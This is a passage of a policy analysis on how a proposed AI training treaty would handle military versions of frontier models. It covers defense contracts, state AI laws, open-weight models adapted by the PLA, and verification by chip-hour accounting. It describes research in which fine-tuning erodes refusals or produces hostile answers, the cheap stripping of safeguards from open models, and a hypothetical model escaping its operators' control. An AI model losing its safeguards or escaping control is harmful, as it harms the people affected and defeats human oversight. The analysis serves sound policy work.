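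Google reportedly gave up more control. Reuters, summarising a report by The Information, writes that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The agreement reportedly states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Alex Turner of Google DeepMind called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Fortune (2026). A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for those purposes.

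The words "should not" support Turner's reading, since OpenAI's published terms use "will not" and "shall not". The promise to adjust filters probably matters more in practice. Even if Google tested its filters thoroughly before delivery, the government could later ask it to loosen them, and the test results would not describe the new settings. The Jerusalem Post notes that the networks involved handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

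A treaty that made developers responsible for filtering would therefore fit OpenAI's arrangement, as the company describes it. Google might have to break either its contract or the treaty. Anthropic could not have complied without redesigning its deployment.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

Changing a filter does not change the model's trained refusals. The Defense Department also asked OpenAI for models that would refuse less, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The request is in contract document "P00003", an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 award. OpenAI's deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

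Whether OpenAI accepted this wording is disputed. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon initially confirmed that the document with the refusal clause was the signed version.

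Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the department had proposed the language in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". No corrected document appears to have become public since.

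The signature page is good evidence that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but it does not show which text was attached. The department's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if a since-replaced contract had contained the phrase. Evans went further and said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. The government could settle the question by releasing the signed text. The contract of 27 February has the same heading on Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

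Both sides accept that the department asked for the clause. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. That may be too strong, because a model that rarely refuses can still be used with filters. But the request makes sense for military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, so a version for targeting would need different training or instructions.

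Outsiders can't resolve this dispute, which matters more to a treaty inspector than the dispute itself. If a treaty required developers to preserve certain refusals, the inspector would have to test the delivered model or read the signed contract to check compliance.

### California's exception for federal contracts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, imposes duties on developers for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning towards the total. It would cover both Model A and its government version, which took 5.01×10^26 operations in all. Delivering the model to the armed forces would normally count as deployment, which includes making a model available to a third party for use.

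Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and summarise their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

But under section 5(d), these duties don't apply where they "strictly" conflict with a contract between the developer and a federal body. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't create such a conflict, because it lets the department use the model for any lawful purpose without stopping the developer from publishing a framework or testing for dangerous abilities. A contract that barred the developer from disclosing anything about the government version would conflict directly with the duty to publish a report on that version, but the developer would still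 have to report on the commercial model.

Anthropic supplied Claude to the department partly through other companies, such as Palantir. A contract between Palantir and Anthropic is not one between "a federal government entity and a frontier developer", so on a plain reading it would not displace the law, even if it contained the same secrecy terms. The department could avoid this problem by signing with the developer directly.

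A federal customer can override parts of a state law by writing a contract that conflicts with them. If a treaty copied the clause, each government could override the treaty's safety duties in the same way, and other countries would probably be unable to read the contract.

SB 53 also narrows the risks that developers have to consider. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer could leave a lawful military cyber operation out of its assessment even if the operation might cause that much harm.

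Some incidents remain reportable anyway. The law lists a loss of control that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident, without the exclusion for federal activity. If the government version of Model A escaped its operators' control and someone died as a result, the company would have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But a company that can't see how the armed forces use its model may never discover the incident, and a secrecy clause in the federal contract could override the duty to report it.

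Developers may also redact their published documents to protect US national security. They must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This rule would be a better model for a treaty than section 5(d), because the developer still has to do the assessment and keep a record that an authorised inspector might read.

### New York's version

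New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that copies much of California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, presumably including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

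Cooley does not list the treatment of federal contracts among the main differences between the two laws. This omission is only weak evidence that New York's duties, like California's, give way to such contracts. Even without an express clause, a state can't enforce a duty that conflicts with valid federal law, including the rules on classified information.

The amendments also removed two provisions that could have mattered more for a military version. One barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the other required them to hire an outside auditor every year. Now neither state's law forbids a developer to deliver a version with weaker safeguards or requires an outsider to check whether the developer tested it. Both laws could also lose force, since the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

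### The European code and the companies' own frameworks

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, a developer that sells a base model in Europe keeps its duties for that model even if it also has defense contracts. Its overall risk assessment generally has to consider versions with few safeguards, which seems to include a military version with fewer refusals.

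The European Commission treats a developer's later modifications as part of the same model. This favours including the military version in the assessment, though the developer could object that it never put that version on the European market. To keep secrets out of the assessment, the developer could give the EU's AI Office test results for an unclassified version with the same refusals removed. Those results would be useful even if the office never saw the version on the classified network.

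There is little evidence on whether companies apply their own safety frameworks to government versions of their models. Anthropic has published no results from its safety testing of Claude Gov. Its 2024 exceptions for intelligence agencies did depend on a model's AI Safety Level, the company's own safety grade. OpenAI's promise not to supply "non-safety trained models" covers training but does not establish that each government version gets its own risk assessment.

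SB 53 puts some legal pressure on these companies. A large developer's framework must apply to its frontier models, with no general exception for government versions, and a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer also explains in that framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new public report, so it writes the test for whether its government version gets one. The penalty is small for a business with quarterly revenue in the billions.

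### What further training can change

Developers can't assume that a model's safety behavior will survive further training, even if nobody intends to weaken it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did. The finding about harmless data is more relevant to a defense ministry that only wants a model to understand its documents.

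Behaviour can also change in areas that the new training did not cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

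Neither experiment used military data, and the 20 per cent figure comes from questions chosen to reveal the problem, so it does not predict how often a government version would misbehave. The comparison with the security class gives some reason for optimism, since military training data could also make its legitimate purpose clear. But both experiments are evidence against assuming that a small amount of training has a small effect. The small share of computing used to adapt Model A for the armed forces therefore does not show how many refusals survived.

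### Which test results carry over?

Test results about dangerous abilities carry over best, but mainly when they show that a model has an ability. If testers find that the commercial Model A can help design a pathogen when its safeguards are off, they should assume that the government version can too, because light further training is unlikely to remove the knowledge. A finding that the commercial model can't do something is less reliable for the government version, because the armed forces may have paid for that skill to be added.

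| Result on the commercial model | Can an inspector rely on it for the government version? |
|---|---|
| It has a dangerous ability with safeguards off | Yes, as a working assumption |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Only in areas far from the further training, and with spot checks |
| It refuses harmful requests | No, retest after any further training |
| Its filters block harmful requests | Only if the same filters run with the same settings |
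| It behaves honestly and stays within its instructions | No, retest |
| It performs reliably at civilian tasks | Not for military tasks |

If the government version has identical weights to the civilian one and differs only in its filters, the test results for the weights carry over in full, provided the testers used the same instructions and tools. An inspector would then need to retest only the system around the model.

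Models need separate reliability tests for military use. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that public results for the four companies' commercial models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She also noted that such testing normally takes much longer than the 2025 contracts seemed to allow, and that the department had recently halved the size of its operational testing office.

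The department tests each new Claude model before use, but its tests can't simply replace a safety inspector's. A customer that wants fewer refusals may record a refusal as a fault, while an inspector may be checking that the model still refuses.

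## What happens when a foreign military adapts an open-weight model?

Anthropic and OpenAI know when they are supplying an army, but a developer that publishes a model's weights may never find out, because anyone can download the model, train it further and run it on their own computers. A foreign army needs no contract to do this, and the developer has no filters or staff that could reveal how the army uses the model.

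### ChatBIT

The best-documented case is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama for open-source intelligence, the kind analysts gather from public material such as news reports. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the work. Two of the six researchers work at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others come from two Beijing universities. Existing language models invented too many facts to be useful for this work, so the team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online.

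Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported the project for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They call the base model Llama 2, but the researchers' paper names LLaMA-13B, and the release date they give, February 2023, fits Meta's first generation of Llama.

Adapting the model took far less computation than training it. LLaMA-13B has 13 billion weights, and Meta trained it on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, puts Meta's training run at about 7.8×10^22 operations. If ChatBIT's records averaged 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 7.8×10^18 operations, a ten-thousandth as much. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips, a single chip could do that in less than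 a day.

Cheung also describes low-rank adaptation, a technique that makes such work even cheaper. A researcher leaves a large grid of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A. The adapted model uses W + BA. If W measures 5,120 by 5,120, it contains about 26 million weights. If B and A are each 8 weights wide on their short side, together they contain about 82,000, or 0.3 per cent as many.

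Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, which was also built from LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four standard measures. These measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so ChatBIT may have gained points partly by picking up the wording of military texts. Cheung gives a more informative example from the paper, in which ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong, although the researchers chose the examples.

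Pomfret and Pang report that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. The 90 per cent figure probably comes from a claim about Vicuna, so it is weak evidence of ChatBIT's ability. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Fine-tuning always uses far less data than pre-training, so the small dataset doesn't prove that the work failed, but it does suggest that most of ChatBIT's ability came from Meta's model.

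There is no public evidence that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. The paper doesn't say whether it did, and Reuters could not confirm what the model can do. Cheung writes that the researchers who built it considered it ready to answer military questions and support operations. They planned to explore using it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse. By then the paper had been public for months. Within days, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies.

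Researchers at two Chinese state arms makers also experimented with Llama. A team at the aircraft maker AVIC had Llama 2 choose general settings for jamming enemy radar while a smaller program made rapid adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at Norinco studied how Llama 2 could direct simulated troops in training exercises.

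### Requests for DeepSeek and Qwen

Since then, the Chinese military has turned to Chinese models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, both publish weights. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, counts dozens of procurement documents over six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek. These are a small share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day.

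The requests cover very different work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one for translation, document writing and flight path analysis, and another for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), summarising a report by two US House committees, quotes the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. The two notices may well concern the same project, and if so, counting both would overstate the evidence.

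IANS also describes a January 2026 request for servers to run Qwen and DeepSeek in a command information system. A later notice required four Chinese model families to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. Another was a request for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. A use-based exemption would have the same difficulty with these records as with American travel forms, because a military doctor's notes are much like a civilian doctor's.

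McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". But their documents are mostly requests, and they concede elsewhere in the article that such records don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws a safer conclusion, using thousands of requests published in 2023 and 2024 as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions.

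Some evidence goes beyond requests. Jamestown Foundation finds that private companies won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools and that some pilots had begun. A senior engineer at an AVIC design institute said his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour and is "powered by DeepSeek", according to Taipei Times (2025). But The Jerusalem Post, which carried the same Reuters investigation, notes that the reporters couldn't establish whether all the products they found had been built.

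| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The ChatBIT paper | Researchers built and tested a military variant of Llama | Whether soldiers or analysts ever used it |
| AVIC's jamming study | Llama 2 helped in a simulation | Whether any aircraft carries such a system |
| Procurement notices | Military units wanted DeepSeek, Qwen and other models | Whether suppliers delivered them |
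| Contract awards | Units chose companies to build DeepSeek tools | Whether the tools work and are in regular use |
| The P60 vehicle | A state arms maker showed it and credited DeepSeek | What DeepSeek does in it, and whether the army has any |
| The AVIC engineer's statement | Some defense engineers use DeepSeek for research | Whether they adapted it |

Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judges it "very likely" that the PLA and Chinese defense firms have built intelligence tools on models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. That seems right, because the models are easy to get and military researchers often write about them. But it is still an inference, and the House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

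The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese military experts who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and say that the more compact V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others worry that open-source components could expose code or leak data.

### Open weights in the US military

The US Defense Department is also looking for open-weight models. Its May 2026 agreements with eight companies for classified networks included the chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Breaking Defense reported that Under Secretary Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department". A spokesperson said that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. The announcement didn't give prices or say when the models would be available. These agreements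 are better evidence of military use than a Chinese procurement notice, because a named supplier has accepted, but they don't show that anyone is using the models.

After the dispute with Anthropic, it is easy to see why open weights attract the department. A supplier can't withdraw weights that the department already holds, and the department can train away refusals without asking. It would need its own engineers or a contractor to do the work, which is less convenient. A foreign army that downloads the same Nemotron weights gets the same freedom without the agreement.

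### Why a licence can't stop an army

Meta's terms forbade the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". A licence relies on users to comply, and the model works equally well if they don't. Meta can close a customer's account on a service it runs, but it cannot switch off a copy of Llama on somebody else's server.

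Meta would also have to discover the breach. It could find out about ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper. If a unit runs a model on an isolated network and publishes nothing, the developer doesn't see the prompts or get any warning. Models are also hard to trace through other products, because users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

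Meta would have little recourse even if it proved a breach. It could revoke the licence, but the PLA would still have the weights. It could sue in China, where a court is unlikely to rule against the army, or in the United States, where a foreign state can usually claim immunity and has little reason to obey a judgment about its military software. Damages would also be hard to calculate because Meta gives the model away.

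Many open models may carry no ban on military use. Restrictions on use are one reason Llama doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI (Fortune, 2024). A developer that wants its model to count as open source under that definition therefore can't forbid military use.

Licences do restrain users who have something to lose. A US defense contractor that ignored Meta's terms could face a lawsuit at home, so Meta's decision to allow American military use had a practical effect. Governments can also restrict which models their own agencies use. The chairmen of the two House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, and that restriction would be much easier to enforce than a Chinese developer's ban on use by the US Army.

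### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on key sensitive state data, and for AI agents that serve national defense, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

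The draft is much less strict about open-source releases. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not giving foreigners access to one through an API.

The DeepSeek and Qwen weights now online would therefore stay available to every army in the world. A new release containing restricted technology would apparently need a licence, and the effect of that requirement depends on how often the ministry refuses one. Beijing has reasons to be lenient. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", although the committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting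 overseas access to its most advanced models.

The draft is also one-sided, as export controls normally are. It could keep a PLA variant of Qwen from leaving China, but it wouldn't stop the PLA from making one. Its strictest controls apply to the military variant, while the base model may already be public.

### What a training treaty would miss

Model B, the imaginary model just under the treaty's cap, would exceed it after 1×10^24 operations of military training. Suppose its developer publishes the weights, and a foreign army does that training to help plan strikes. The model would then be over the cap, but neither party would have broken the treaty, because the developer's own run was civilian and under the cap, and the army is exempt.

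Removing the military exemption would put the army's government formally in breach, but inspectors would still have to find the adaptation. Under the assumptions above, 1×10^24 operations would occupy a thousand chips for one to three months. Inspectors might notice that, but they would have no chance of noticing a project the size of ChatBIT.

The army's government might also not have signed the treaty. It would then get a model nearly as good as the best the treaty allows, for free, from developers in countries that had signed.

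Negotiators could make the developer responsible for every model derived from its own. But the developer can't see how others use the weights, so the only safe way to comply would be to stop publishing them. It would be more honest to propose a limit on release and debate it openly. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, criticizes global AI forums for paying little attention to military use of open models.

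### Limit the training or the release?

One response is for the treaty to cover all large training runs, whoever orders them. Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, but almost any army can adapt one. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and infer that slowing those labs would also slow the PLA. By the same reasoning, limiting civilian training runs would also limit the capabilities of the models that militaries can download.

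That supports the civilian cap, but it doesn't by itself justify including military runs. The reason to include them is that weights can also move from military to civilian users. If a state trained a model above the cap under its military exemption and then published the weights, civilians everywhere would have a model that no civilian developer could lawfully train. Covering military runs would prevent this. A narrower rule against releasing exempt models would also prevent it, but only if the state kept its word once it had trained the model.

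A training cap does not restrict smaller models, however, such as the one ChatBIT was built on. Meta's training run for that model, LLaMA-13B, was about 1,300 times smaller than the hypothetical cap. Even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans new runs above 10^24 operations, would not have banned it.

Limiting the release of weights addresses this. If an army can use a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor the army's use and cut it off, and the army can't retrain the weights. The case for such limits is stronger now than when ChatBIT appeared. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous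 for general release. According to the committee, stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

Militaries can also gain abilities from closed-weight models through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation. A PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit wanted help with sensitive military source code but couldn't trust an outside model with classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. Another team used Claude, although Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China and monitors for violations.

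Distillation is still a weaker route than downloading the weights, which provides the whole model at once. These researchers were building small, specialised models, and the developer has some chance of detecting them while they collect the model's answers.

The better objection to release limits is that they do little if only one country imposes them. Stricter limits from Meta might have slowed the Chinese military researchers who wrote about Llama in 2024. But the PLA now asks for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax in its notices, so closing Llama would make little difference. China would have to join, which would mean giving up a policy that has spread its models widely. Airbnb, for example, told the House investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on American servers for customer support. A general ban on publishing weights would take such models away from a very large number of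 civilian users to hinder a few armies that already have copies.

A narrower limit seems easier to defend. Before publishing a model, the developer would test it with its safeguards removed, since a foreign army can remove them. If the model showed certain abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks unaided, the developer would keep the weights private. Models like LLaMA-13B would pass. The training cap would still be necessary for models so capable that states don't want anyone, including the developer, to hold the weights. China's draft is lenient, but it suggests that Beijing might accept having to approve some releases in advance.

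## Can inspectors check civilian AI development when the model is also a defense asset?

Anyone, including an inspector, can study an open-weight model. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, and once soldiers depend on such a model, the state has its own reasons to keep outsiders away from it. Suppose a company trained Model A, the hypothetical model trained with 5×10^26 operations, before the treaty took effect and supplied it to the armed forces. It now wants to train a civilian successor, and inspectors have to check that the new run stays below the cap of 10^26 operations. The government may object that the inspectors would learn defense secrets by doing so.

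Whether that objection is a good one depends on what the inspectors need to know.

| What the state might withhold | Why | Does a check on the size of a civilian run need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief could copy the armed forces' model | Usually not, since a fingerprint identifies the model |
| Training data | It may show what the armed forces want the model to know | The amount, and perhaps a sample |
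| Evaluation results | They show what the model can do in a war | No |
| Locations of chips | An enemy could attack the data centers | Yes |
| Numbers of chips | They show how much AI the state can train and run | Yes |
| Prompts | They may contain plans and targets | No, only how much computing went into answering them |
| Known weaknesses | An enemy could exploit them | No |

Inspectors need to know where the chips are and how many there are. For much of the rest, they need only the total number of training operations. A rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9×10^25 operations, just under the cap. The developer would have to disclose the number of weights and tokens, which companies often treat as trade secrets, but it wouldn't have to show anyone the weights or the data.

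Safety duties are harder to check. To judge whether a developer tested its model properly, an inspector has to see the test results, including any weaknesses found. If Model A's commercial and government versions share most of their training, a technique that bypasses one version's refusals may also work on the other. The state therefore has a reason to classify a test report about the civilian product, though the reason is weaker for flaws that any paying customer could find.

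### What the United States keeps secret now

When the US government redacted the contract papers that The Intercept obtained, it cited corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy. A developer could also cite corporate confidentiality to a treaty inspector, even for a product that no army uses.

Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. Democratic Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 6 July that earlier requests had produced no details of the contracts with AI companies, except that they allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full terms of the eight agreements announced in May, whether the terms were identical, and whether the department uses AI to help select targets. She requested replies by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

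Few of the senator's questions concern the size of a training run, so an inspector checking a cap wouldn't need the answers. But a development-based exemption depends on who ordered the run, and contracts are the main evidence of that. A government that won't show those contracts to a senator is unlikely to show them to foreign inspectors.

Evaluation results are becoming secret too, even for commercial models. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to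 other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is private but not classified (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, so even US allies would not know them.

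According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, government advisers told representatives of more than ten companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that open-weight models would stay outside this round of testing. The report also cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice. In her view, a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

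Five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release its framework for testing AI models (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

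There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because publishing a cyber benchmark would help developers train for the test, and detailed results could help attackers. These reasons don't obviously apply to the rules of the procedure, which the government chose not to classify. Secrecy is a problem for a treaty because the results can become state secrets before a model goes on sale, whether or not the military ever uses the model.

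The administration has also made a more public agreement with developers. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed that companies should hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The commitment is nonbinding, and an auditor hired by the developer is much less independent than a treaty inspector, but developers would at least get used to outsiders checking their work.

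### The dead zone

Secrecy has ended arms control talks before. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe, tries to explain why this happens with some technologies and not others. Any agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn about other weapons. The difficulty depends partly on two properties of the technology.

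Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production lines and operate in different places, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit costs little. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is risky because an inspector who comes to check one use is likely to see others.

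| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Aircraft and ships: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

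Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used by both the military and the civilian economy, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They studied 24 technologies, splitting some into periods, and placed five cases in the dead zone. States reached an agreement in only one of the five, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification protocol.

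The main example is anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the two countries agreed during the same period to inspect each other's missiles.

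Civilian and military versions of a technology can also become easier to distinguish over time. In 1964, talks on freezing ballistic missiles failed largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

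Vaynman and Volpe expect "insurmountable challenges" with AI. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine how it works inside, and states will refuse such inspections because so many other systems will use the same technology.

### Where a shared base model fits

A base model with both civilian and defense customers seems to belong in the dead zone. Its government version may have the same weights as the commercial one, and if not, the two still share nearly all their training. Conversion is also fast, since under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips, 10,000 chips could do the 1×10^24 operations of extra training for Model A's government version in about three to eight days. The two versions run in different places, but only after training.

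Integration is just as high, because armed forces and businesses use the same models for very different kinds of work and making another copy costs almost nothing.

Vaynman and Volpe's analysis applies much less well to the training run, which the treaty would cap. They studied weapons and the platforms that carry them, and left out components such as microprocessors, technologies that merely support or improve weapons, and means of production. A general-purpose model and the chips that train it arguably fall into these excluded categories. They say that most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no agreements limit them, but they think states had little to gain from such limits. Their evidence therefore doesn't directly test a treaty on AI training.

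Frontier training runs are rare and expensive, and in that respect they are more like enriching uranium than operating a chatbot. States accepted inspectors in nuclear plants partly because the inspectors learned little there about the rest of the armed forces. But a data center is less isolated than an enrichment plant, because its chips may train a model one month and serve banks, hospitals and perhaps a defense agency the next.

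A cap on the size of runs doesn't by itself require anyone to tell military AI from civilian AI. A run of 5×10^26 operations exceeds the cap whoever ordered it. Inspectors have to ask whether a run is military only because the treaty exempts military runs, so the exemption brings back much of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. States could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Vaynman and Volpe think this may be tolerable, but it would defeat the purpose of a training cap.

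### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors can check a cap by accounting for all computing time, as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material. In the method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors first locate the chips. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and the inspectors verify enough entries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

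At the highest training speed that Denain and Wu assume for a chip, a run of 10^26 operations needs at least 79 million chip-hours. A data center with fewer than about 9,000 such chips couldn't finish it within a year, so inspectors can clear that site by counting its chips, provided it works alone. A site with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours every 90 days. Its operator has to account for at least 137 million of them, or 63 per cent, before inspectors can rule out a run that reaches the cap in that period. Faster chips would raise that share, so inspectors need to know the type of chip as well as the number.

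To verify an entry, inspectors could repeat a small part of the declared training and see whether they get the same result. They would need the code, some data and a saved copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose running this check in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, though they call such a facility "a tall order".

Small sites can also work together. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out one large run over a network, and that a state trying to hide a violation would have good reason to do so. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor sites that look harmless by themselves.

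### Which methods exist?

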